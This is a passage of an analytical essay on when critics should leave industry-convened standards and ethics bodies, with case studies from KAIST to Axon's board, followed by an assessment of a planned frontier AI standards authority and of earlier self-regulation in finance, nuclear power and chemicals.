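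Joint boycotts are rare, but one worked quickly. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers refused to work with KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They wanted KAIST's president to promise that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He did, and they called off the boycott within a week. KAIST is not a standards body, though, and it may have had to give up little to make the promise. Exits from standards and advisory bodies are mostly less encouraging.

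### The US facial recognition talks

In 2015, privacy groups left talks that the US government, not industry, had convened. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, wanted the talks to produce a voluntary but enforceable code of conduct for companies that use facial recognition. NTIA's record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, shows that companies, trade associations and privacy groups first met in February 2014.

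The privacy groups joined working groups and suggested text, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) submitted an ethical framework. The privacy groups wanted companies to ask people's permission in many situations. At a minimum, they said, people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name. The industry participants would not agree to that, and couldn't agree among themselves on any concrete situation where a company should need permission.

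After 16 months of US talks on facial recognition standards, all nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group and one of the nine, published their joint statement (EFF, 2015). *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (Grant, 2015), for the Consumer Federation of America, explained that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University noted that most leading companies already turned on facial recognition only for customers who chose it (CIO, *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*). The trade associations were therefore defending a weaker rule than many of their own members followed.

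NetChoice, a trade association that stayed, said it hoped the groups would come back but that their absence "won't stop us", according to a news report that Consumer Watchdog (2015) republished. It expected agreement on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing. The list did not include consent to being identified.

The talks resumed six weeks later and ended in June 2016 with recommendations instead of an enforceable code. According to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, the advertising industry's trade body said it had learned from a broad set of stakeholders over 28 months. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), the recommendations merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" most issues and never asked them to get consent. The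 federation thought their one merit was helping to make the case for a law.

The walkout did not get a consent rule into the text. But the advocates could still rely on a 2008 Illinois law that required companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law, though the suit began before the walkout and so was not a result of it.

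### Copy protection at the World Wide Web Consortium

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes technical standards for the web. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded it in 1994, and its members include universities and nonprofits as well as companies. Industry did not convene it, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accused the W3C's largest corporate members of dominating the dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that lets browsers play copy-protected video.

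EFF's concern was partly legal. US law restricts breaking a digital lock even when the person does not intend to infringe copyright. A security researcher who broke one to look for a dangerous flaw could therefore face a lawsuit.

EFF first objected to the whole project, then offered to drop its objection if W3C's members signed a covenant to sue under the laws on digital locks only alongside another legal claim. A film company could still have sued a pirate for copyright infringement, but not a researcher whose only offence was breaking the lock. W3C's leaders rejected this and suggested a non-binding discussion group, which would have reported long after the standard was finished, according to EFF. The Center for Democracy and Technology then proposed protecting only researchers who revealed leaks of private data. EFF reported that Netflix's representative dismissed the idea and W3C's chief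 executive effectively ended discussion of it.

Other members put their dissent on record. The Ethereum Foundation (2017), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, published the formal objection it had submitted in April. In July Berners-Lee decided to go ahead with the standard. According to W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision*, he found some objections already addressed, overruled others, and thought the standard improved on what users had. One objector, Halpin (2017), replied that W3C had rejected the covenant for lack of consensus and could have rejected the standard for the same reason.

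EFF became the first member to appeal. It argued that W3C had never put the covenant to its membership (EFF). W3C said the overwhelming majority of participants had rejected the covenant. Both may be right, if W3C meant participants in the discussion and EFF meant a formal vote of all members. In the vote on the appeal, 108 members supported the standard, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained, according to Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017). Although W3C is supposed to work by consensus, about 42% of the members taking part declined to support the standard.

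W3C published the standard without a covenant. EFF then resigned, too late to affect the standard. W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate* called the dispute an offshoot of a larger one about copy protection and the laws behind it. That's fair, since W3C couldn't repeal those laws, but its members could have promised not to use them against researchers. EFF said it would continue in the courts and legislatures, though in 2024 a US appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge it had backed.

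### Google's ethics council

Google set up its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and closed it before it met. The eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as military uses of AI, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that the council would have no set agenda and no veto over projects.

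The dispute over Google's AI ethics council was about who had a seat on it. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat within days, saying the council was not the right forum for him to do this work. Thousands of Google employees then called on the company to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigrants (AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019)). DIGIT reported that appointing a drone company's chief executive had also revived an older argument about Google's military work.

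Luciano Floridi, who also sat on the EU's expert group, kept his seat but publicly called James's appointment a grave error and recommended that Google remove her. Google ended the whole council instead. In an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the company said the council couldn't function as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

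Acquisti's refusal alone probably would not have closed the council, because Google could have invited another privacy researcher. The employees' protest had more force because Google couldn't so easily replace thousands of them. But they had asked for only one change in membership, and the council's closure left no outsider with a seat.

### Facial recognition at the Partnership on AI

Industry founded the Partnership on AI, but by 2020 more than half of its 100-odd members were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold facial recognition, and EFF, the ACLU and Amnesty International, which had led or supported bans on it. The partnership published an educational resource on the technology and took no position on whether anyone should use it.

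Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not found that the partnership changed companies' attitudes. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and concluded that the partnership's work could not be reconciled with that position. It named no conditions in the letter under which it would stay.

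Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge. On facial recognition, she said that the partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and that it wouldn't always be best placed to take a stance.

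That is a reasonable policy, but the partnership had taken a firm position on another contested technology when it opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial. The obvious difference is that some of its most powerful members sold facial recognition. Lyons didn't mention this, and outsiders can't tell whether it mattered.

Access Now did not get the partnership to change its position, though it had not made that a condition of staying. In June, Amazon and Microsoft had temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police during mass protests. The timing suggests that outside pressure had influenced the two companies more than a year of meetings had.

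### Reporters Without Borders and the EU code

The European Commission convened the drafting of the EU's code of practice, and independent chairs wrote it, though providers had better access than other participants. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, wanted the code to protect access to reliable information, including against deepfakes. It took part until the third draft, published on 11 March 2025 (European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025)).

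That draft let companies choose whether to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. RSF withdrew on 2 April (Agence Europe, *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*). Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, complained that the draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. In posts that Berthier (2025) shared, RSF blamed the technology industry's influence and refused to act as "useful idiots".

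Other critics continued to participate. In a joint letter that month, *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, 2025), civil society participants acknowledged the chairs' efforts but objected that the draft had made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary.

WAN-IFRA (2023), the world association of news publishers, had shown another way to object without leaving. It helped draft a charter on AI in journalism in a working group that RSF itself had convened, then declined to endorse the final text.

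Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also objected, writing on 25 March that they had never intended these assessments to be voluntary, according to *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025).

The final code of July 2025 tells signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they identify systemic risks, but names only four risks that they must always assess. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that had worked on the code, called the text a significant step but criticised the closed-door process with industry.

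RSF predicted that the process would fail, but most leading developers signed the result. Nobody can separate the effect of RSF's exit from that of the letters. The legislators' letter probably mattered more, because the legislators could say with some authority what the law meant.

### Axon's ethics board

The less famous case of Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, is the most useful for researchers who advise a company. Axon convened an AI ethics board that had real influence for several years. The company kept facial recognition off its cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting social media data, and board members credited their advice for both decisions.

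In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against even a narrow trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and public places. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had not consulted the board, although the board's operating principles required him to. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the board.

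Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI Ethics Board, including the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, resigned four days after the company announced plans for a Taser drone (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022). Axon said the same day that it was halting the project (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022).

The halt didn't last. By April 2023 Axon was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought a drone manufacturer, though it still had no armed drone for sale. It had also replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executives. The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website.

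The board's earlier success has weakened too. In December 2025, up to 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition (EFF 2025). Smith called this early-stage field research, not a product launch, while Friedman worried about the lack of public debate and expert vetting (Daily Herald). Even so, the board's advice had kept the feature off the cameras for about six years, longer than the resignations stopped the drone plan.

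### Why some exits changed more than others

| Body | Who convened it | Who left or protested | What they wanted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US facial recognition talks | Government; critics said industry dominated | Nine advocates | Consent in some situations | No consent rule |
| W3C | Tim Berners-Lee; EFF said large companies dominated | One member | Legal protection for researchers | No covenant |
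| Google's council | Industry | One invitee, then thousands of employees | For the employees, removal of a member | Google closed the council |
| Partnership on AI | Industry | One member | A ban on some facial recognition | No position |
| EU code of practice | European Commission; critics said industry had too much influence | One participant | Protection for reliable information | A partly stronger text, for unclear reasons |
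| Axon's board | Industry | Nine of twelve members | An end to the drone plan | A temporary halt |

It helps if many people refuse or leave together, but that isn't enough. All nine advocates left the facial recognition talks, and the talks continued because the trade associations could still produce a document without them. How hard people are to replace seems to matter more. Google depended on its employees, and Axon, which sells to public agencies, would have struggled to find nine equally credible advisers that week.

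Timing also helped at Axon, where the members resigned before the company had a product to defend. EFF, by contrast, left W3C after the final vote, when there was nothing left to negotiate.

A precise demand makes it possible to check whether a body has met it, and KAIST's president could satisfy the boycotters with one statement. But EFF's demand was just as precise, and it failed. What each body stood to lose by conceding may explain the difference. Axon gave up little by pausing a product it could resume later, whereas W3C would have risked a break with some of its largest members.

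Publicity makes an exit harder to ignore, and the people leaving can do more if they have another venue, such as state law, where consent rules were available. A critic who leaves the only body working on a problem may just end up with less information.

A departure can easily get too much credit for events that soon follow it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", The Straits Times reported. News of a planned industry standards body followed within days, but the companies had begun discussing it before Coxon left, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

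These cases can't show how often exits work, because they were chosen for being public and well documented, and people who leave quietly rarely make the news. The record also omits successful threats to resign. Suppose 100 members threaten to resign, 40 get what they want and stay, and 6 of the 60 who leave bring about a change. Someone who studied only the departures would find a 10% success rate, although 46 of the 100 members achieved something.

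### What a strict member's exit costs

Leaving can make a standard weaker. Suppose a body has five members who want strictness of 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80. They vote as in the earlier example, except that any of them can propose an amendment. No proposal can beat the median, 50, because the members at 50, 70 and 80 would vote down anything lower, and those at 20, 30 and 50 would vote down anything higher.

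If the two strictest members, at 70 and 80, resign, the remaining three want 20, 30 and 50. The median, which sets the standard, falls from 50 to 30, and the member who wants 50 is now outvoted two to one.

The convenor's choice of replacements can undo this or make it worse. The standard stays at 50 if both newcomers want at least 50, but falls to 20 if both want 20.

Resigning does less harm when the convenor controls the proposals. If these five members sat on the convenor-controlled body in the earlier example, with its fallback of 10, the result would be 30 both before and after the two resignations. But if a law had set the fallback at 50, the two resignations would let the remaining members replace it with 30.

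Leaving can also be worthwhile if it makes a strict law more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a law that sets strictness at 60, and the body's own standard applies otherwise. If the strict members stay and the body settles on 50, the expected strictness is 52. If they leave and it settles on 30, the chance of a law would have to rise to about 73% to give the same expected strictness. If the body would settle on 30 whether or not they stay, staying gives only 36, and any increase in the chance of a law favours leaving, ignoring the loss of access.

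### Critics outside and moderates inside

People who leave may also help those who stay through the radical flank effect, which is the change in a moderate group's support or bargaining power that comes from having more radical allies. The effect is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or if a company settles with the moderates to avoid something worse, but negative if the radicals discredit everyone who shares their cause.

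A member of an AI safety panel might ask for tests before a company uses a model internally, while campaigners outside demand that the company stop building such models. If the campaigners make it more likely that a strict law will follow if the panel fails, they give moderates like this member the better fallback they need.

Some evidence supports the effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose as other Black activists became more militant. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) found that more moderate ideas, such as a carbon tax, got more attention in American news coverage of climate change after activists began urging institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. That campaign is a fairly close parallel because the activists' main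 tactic was refusing to take part.

Other findings are less helpful to boycotters. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found in experiments that a faction's radical tactics increased support for a more moderate faction, but a radical agenda did not. Researchers who decline an invitation and publish a letter are using moderate tactics, even if their demands are radical. The experiments also measured public support, whereas a panel member needs bargaining power with a company.

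Radicals can also harm their own cause. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protest, such as blocking roads, reduced support for the protesters' movement. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared nonviolent antigovernment campaigns that had an armed movement alongside them with those that did not. They found no general benefit from the armed movement and some sign that it hurt campaigns by reducing participation, though armed conflict is very different from work on a standards committee.

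The cases above don't settle the matter either. At W3C, the Center for Democracy and Technology's proposal was much more moderate than EFF's, and it failed anyway. At the US facial recognition talks, every privacy advocate who had attended throughout left, so the walkout could strengthen hardly anyone inside. Critics who want to use the effect should agree on who will stay. People with technical skills and access to the drafts are probably more useful inside, and those with a public following outside. The two groups should also agree not to accuse each other of selling out or of extremism, since a company could use either accusation to dismiss them both.

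### Exit conditions, minority reports and letters

Members find it easier to recognise a good reason to leave if they wrote it down before joining. Afterwards they have colleagues they like and work they don't want to abandon, and each new disappointment may seem only slightly worse than the last. A usable condition names an event that other people could confirm, for example:

- The body publishes a standard over the written objection of every independent member.
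- The company launches a product without a consultation that the charter requires.
- The convenor refuses twice, in writing, to let the body discuss internal use of models.
- A new agreement stops members from criticising the body in public.

"The company stops taking safety seriously" is too vague a condition, because the member can always decide it hasn't happened yet. Each condition should also have a response and a deadline. Some breaches call for a written complaint and thirty days to fix the problem, while others, like Axon's, may justify leaving within the week.

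A member who tells the convenor their conditions for staying makes the threat to resign more credible, but also shows the convenor how far it can go before they leave. One compromise is to disclose the procedural conditions, which the convenor can easily meet, and share the rest privately with a colleague outside the body, who can ask the member six months later why they have not resigned.

A minority report lets members dissent without giving up their votes. It states which parts of the text they reject, why, and what they would replace them with. It works best if the charter requires the body to publish it alongside the main text, since few readers will look for a separate blog post. W3C let members file formal objections, but a general right to object didn't get them the covenant. Former members can sometimes publish something similar. NTIA lists a joint statement from Bedoya and seven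 advocacy groups, most of which had walked out, directly below the recommendations they opposed. Axon's former advisers published their own report on armed drones in January 2023, with recommendations lawmakers could use.

When a member resigns, outsiders need to be able to check the reasons. The Axon letter is a good model because it gives the date of the announcement, the 8–4 vote, the difference between the trial the board had considered and the plan Axon announced, and the consultation commitment that Axon had bypassed. It also lists the board's achievements, which makes the criticism more believable.

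Access Now's letter is harder to check because it gives no example of a meeting or decision from which the partnership had excluded civil society. Lyons was equally vague, declining to name the companies that had changed their behaviour, so readers had to choose whom to trust. EFF's letter to W3C describes the rejected covenant precisely, but its claim that many members' representatives privately hated the standard can't be confirmed without identifying them.

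A good letter also includes what the member asked for and when, how the body replied, what the member doesn't know, and what would persuade them to return. Attaching the correspondence is better still, but the membership agreement often won't allow it. W3C kept individual votes secret, and EFF said W3C's leadership had censured it for revealing even the rough proportions of a vote. Before joining, a researcher should therefore secure the right to publish her own votes, objections and reasons for leaving.

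## Deciding on a live case: the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A researcher invited to advise the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would have very little information about it. As of 5 December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had apparently not launched it, published a charter or appointed anyone. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times. Most of the details come from a 24 September report in The Information, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, so some researchers may have to decide soon.

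### The reported plan

SAFA would write standards for companies that develop the most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that it would also support outside organisations that test models before release, set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, work out what developers' voluntary commitments mean in practice, and decide what qualifications independent auditors need. The last of these may matter most, because a developer could dismiss a critical report by pointing out that SAFA had never approved the critic.

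The companies' working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

The scope was also unsettled. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face assessment in the first round, according to 李's Chinese summary of the September report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, and SAFA would set that threshold. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out that nobody has said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

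For chief executive, the working group had considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

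The companies had reportedly not yet approached some of these people, and it was unclear whether all of them were still under consideration. The list is therefore not evidence that anyone on it supports SAFA. A casual reader could easily think it is, so a body can start to benefit from respected people's names before it has approached them.

Both possible advisers know the subject very well, but neither is an outsider. Barnes's organisation, METR, assesses OpenAI and Anthropic, and SAFA would set the qualifications for evaluators like METR. Christiano has a duty to an organisation connected with one of the three founders. These are reasons to add advisers who have no such ties and to keep Barnes out of decisions about who qualifies as an auditor, but not to exclude either of them.

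### How the plan lost its supervisor

Hassabis proposed the authority in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). It would be an American body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers under federal supervision with funding from the securities industry. At first, developers could voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that independent members should hold a majority on the board and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

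Under Hassabis's proposal, as quoted by Asianet Newsable, the body would update its tests every quarter at first to keep them useful. Later, it would write tests that it kept hidden from developers so that they couldn't train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary".

The White House took up a version of this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described it as calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of state-of-the-art models. Progress on the draft had reportedly stalled by 28 August, according to *US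 still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told President Trump their concerns about an industry-funded regulator and stalled it. In July, Musk had called Hassabis's framework a good starting point for discussion.

The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find industry consensus before the government got involved. That condition gives any large company that dislikes the idea something close to a veto. The three went ahead without the government. They had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Some company representatives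 still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

| | Hassabis's proposal (July) | Reported plan (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Federal | None planned |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Board | Independent majority | Not reported |
| Testing | By the body, with federal agencies | Support for outside testers; own testing undecided |
| Duty to take part | Voluntary, then a condition of deployment in the US | Not reported |
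| Slowing development | Could coordinate it | Not reported |

An idea that is "not reported", such as an independent majority on the board, may still be in the companies' draft. But a researcher who liked the July proposal shouldn't assume that she is being invited to join the body it described. Hassabis, who wrote the proposal, stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He plans to spend more time on policy, which could help SAFA, but he no longer runs the laboratory that would have to follow its rules.

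### Supporters and critics

Hassabis's proposal got unusually wide support. Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it excellent. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulation, saw merit in it. They were all responding to a proposal for a body that would answer to the federal government, so their praise doesn't automatically apply to one that would not.

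The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for something different. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. SAFA may be what they think they can get, which is a respectable reason to build it, though less so if they later tell legislators that it is enough.

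Safety researchers had already criticised the stronger July version. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety nonprofit, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of whether companies complied and a clear plan for making the rules mandatory. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. Aaron Scher and Eli Tyre pointed out that testing before release might miss models that a company used only internally, where Scher thought much of the risk lay. Connor Leahy wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence instead of giving the industry regulatory power.

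Soares's objection is harder to answer now than it was in July. Hassabis envisaged that a developer whose model failed the tests would eventually lose access to the American market. The September reports mention no consequence for failing. If there is none, a company could run every test SAFA recommended, learn that its model was dangerous and release it anyway.

#### Whether some standard soon beats none

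Defenders can reply that waiting for a better body means having none for some time. Kahn doubted that FINRA was the right model, but thought something like it might be the closest thing available under the current administration. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agreed with critics that the risk of capture was heightened, but thought the proposal much better than doing nothing, provided that people also built the government supervisor: "You need an SEC to your FINRA." An early standard also gives people something definite to criticise and improve.

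This argument depends on what would otherwise happen, and alternatives now exist. California, New York and the European Union have laws on frontier models. The six signatories of September's White House accord, including Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company, also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord includes companies whose heads had opposed the industry-funded regulator.

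The accord also has earlier deadlines. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

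This gap is probably the best argument for SAFA. Six large companies are about to hire auditors who have no agreed standard to audit against, and SAFA could write one. But on the reported timetable, some auditors will start work before SAFA opens. By then the companies may have got used to whatever those auditors accept.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more cynical in the September report, as summarised by 李, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to respond to worries about risk, and that it may not solve the problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the Forum to support standards, so they should be able to explain what SAFA would do that the Forum can't.

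#### Whether it would be a cartel

The "cartel" charge from Aidan Gomez of Cohere combines two claims. One is that the three companies have formed a cartel in the ordinary sense, which is an agreement among competitors to limit competition, usually to raise profits. Nothing public shows that they have made such an agreement, and testing their own models more carefully would mostly raise their costs.

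The more plausible worry is that a standard could burden smaller rivals more than the companies that write it. Suppose the required tests cost $10 million a model. That is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 5% of the budget of one that spends $200 million. Hassabis's proposal exempted models below the frontier, which would protect most small companies. But the founders would influence where the frontier begins, and a rival that crosses it later would have to follow rules it didn't help write. Leaving Meta and open-source developers out of the first round saves them some trouble at first but has the same drawback.

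An adviser can check whether this worry is justified. It would be much weaker if any developer above the threshold could join with the same vote as a founder, if SAFA published the evidence for its threshold, and if a company could appeal to someone the founders didn't appoint.

### FINRA, INPO and Responsible Care

Older industries have tried self-regulation with and without government backing. The results vary a lot, and much of the difference seems to come from whether companies could ignore the body regulating them.

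FINRA is a private organisation, but it gets much of its power from American law. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to belong, so expulsion puts it out of that business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, can overturn its penalties and can inspect it. In 1996, for example, the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years to improve its enforcement.

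Supervision has not made FINRA strict enough for its critics. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, told reporters that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises firms involved in securities litigation, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled none.

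The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more encouraging case. American utilities set it up in 1979, months after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but it tells chief executives how their peers' plants have performed, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

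In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that the utilities took this seriously because a bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore had a reason to worry about the worst operator. Rees also showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner listened only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used its power. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a damning assessment of the owner's management, and the two top executives left in 1988.

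AI developers also have reason to fear one another's accidents. But the utilities of the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their reactors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, so they may be much less willing to share their failures.

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on subjects such as pollution and worker safety. In its early years the programme did not require outside checks, and the association did not expel members for failing to follow the codes.

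Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic releases that factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 and compared each factory's total with the amount expected for its size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than companies outside the programme.

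King and Lenox thought that, without sanctions, some companies were using the programme's good name to hide poor performance. Companies may also have joined because they expected trouble reducing their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 1988 to 2001. They estimated that joining raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The association later required outside certification, so neither study covers the programme as it works now.

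| Body | Must companies join? | Government's role | What a poor performer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, to deal with the public | The SEC supervises the body | Fines and expulsion from the business |
| INPO | No, but all operators did | A regulator supervises the plants | Embarrassment, higher premiums and, from the regulator, closure |
| Responsible Care before outside certification | Only to stay in the trade association | None in the programme | Very little |
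| SAFA as reported | Unknown | None planned | Unknown |

On what is known so far, SAFA looks most like early Responsible Care. But it has a few famous founders rather than well over a hundred chemical companies, so journalists would notice if a founder ignored its standards. That might create some of the peer pressure that helped INPO, but only if SAFA publishes which companies complied.

The companies could add sanctions without waiting for the government. Members could agree by contract that SAFA will name any company that skips a test, suspend it after a second offence and keep the deposit it paid on joining. These sanctions are much weaker than closing a plant, but much stronger than nothing. If a founder refused to agree even to being named, the adviser would learn something useful about its commitment to testing.

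### Checking an adviser's invitation

Suppose SAFA invites a researcher to become a scientific adviser. In the table below, "known" means one of the companies has publicly confirmed the claim, and "reported" means the claim comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

| Check | What she would want to know | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Whether SAFA covers testing before release, incidents and auditors | Reported: yes |
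| Agenda | Whether it covers models used only inside a company | Unknown |
| Agenda | Whether it may discuss the pace of development | Unknown |
| Control | Who is convening it | Known: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Control | Whether a government supervises it | Reported: no |
| Control | Who votes, who pays and who can change the remit | Unknown |
| Influence | Whether advisers see drafts early or can block a text | Unknown |
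| Influence | Who else might advise | Reported: Barnes and Christiano, among others |
| Influence | What happens to a member that breaks a standard | Unknown |
| Cost | Hours, payment and use of the adviser's name | Unknown |
| Terms | Whether advisers can publish dissent and reasons for leaving | Unknown |

Only one of the eleven answers is known, and seven are unknown. If she accepted a public title now, she would be lending SAFA her reputation with almost no information about it. She should first ask for the draft charter and the advisers' agreement, and check especially the terms on publication and exit.

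Waiting also has a drawback, because an adviser could probably change the most while the charter is being drafted. Once the founders have agreed on voting rules, each will have a reason to resist changing them. An adviser who joins after the launch may be able to improve a test but not influence who can refuse to run it.

A reasonable compromise would be for her to comment on the draft charter for sixty days without a title. The companies would agree not to mention her name, and she would keep the right to publish her suggestions. She could then compare the charter with what she had asked for and decide whether to join. This arrangement would give the companies her advice, so if they insisted on announcing her before she had seen the charter, she could reasonably suspect that they mainly wanted the announcement.

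Two of the unknowns deserve her special attention: whether SAFA's duties begin before a company uses a model internally, and whether SAFA must reply publicly to its advisers. A yes to both would answer Tyre and Scher's criticism and make it harder for the companies to ignore her quietly, though it wouldn't make SAFA strong.

### A decision sum with invented numbers

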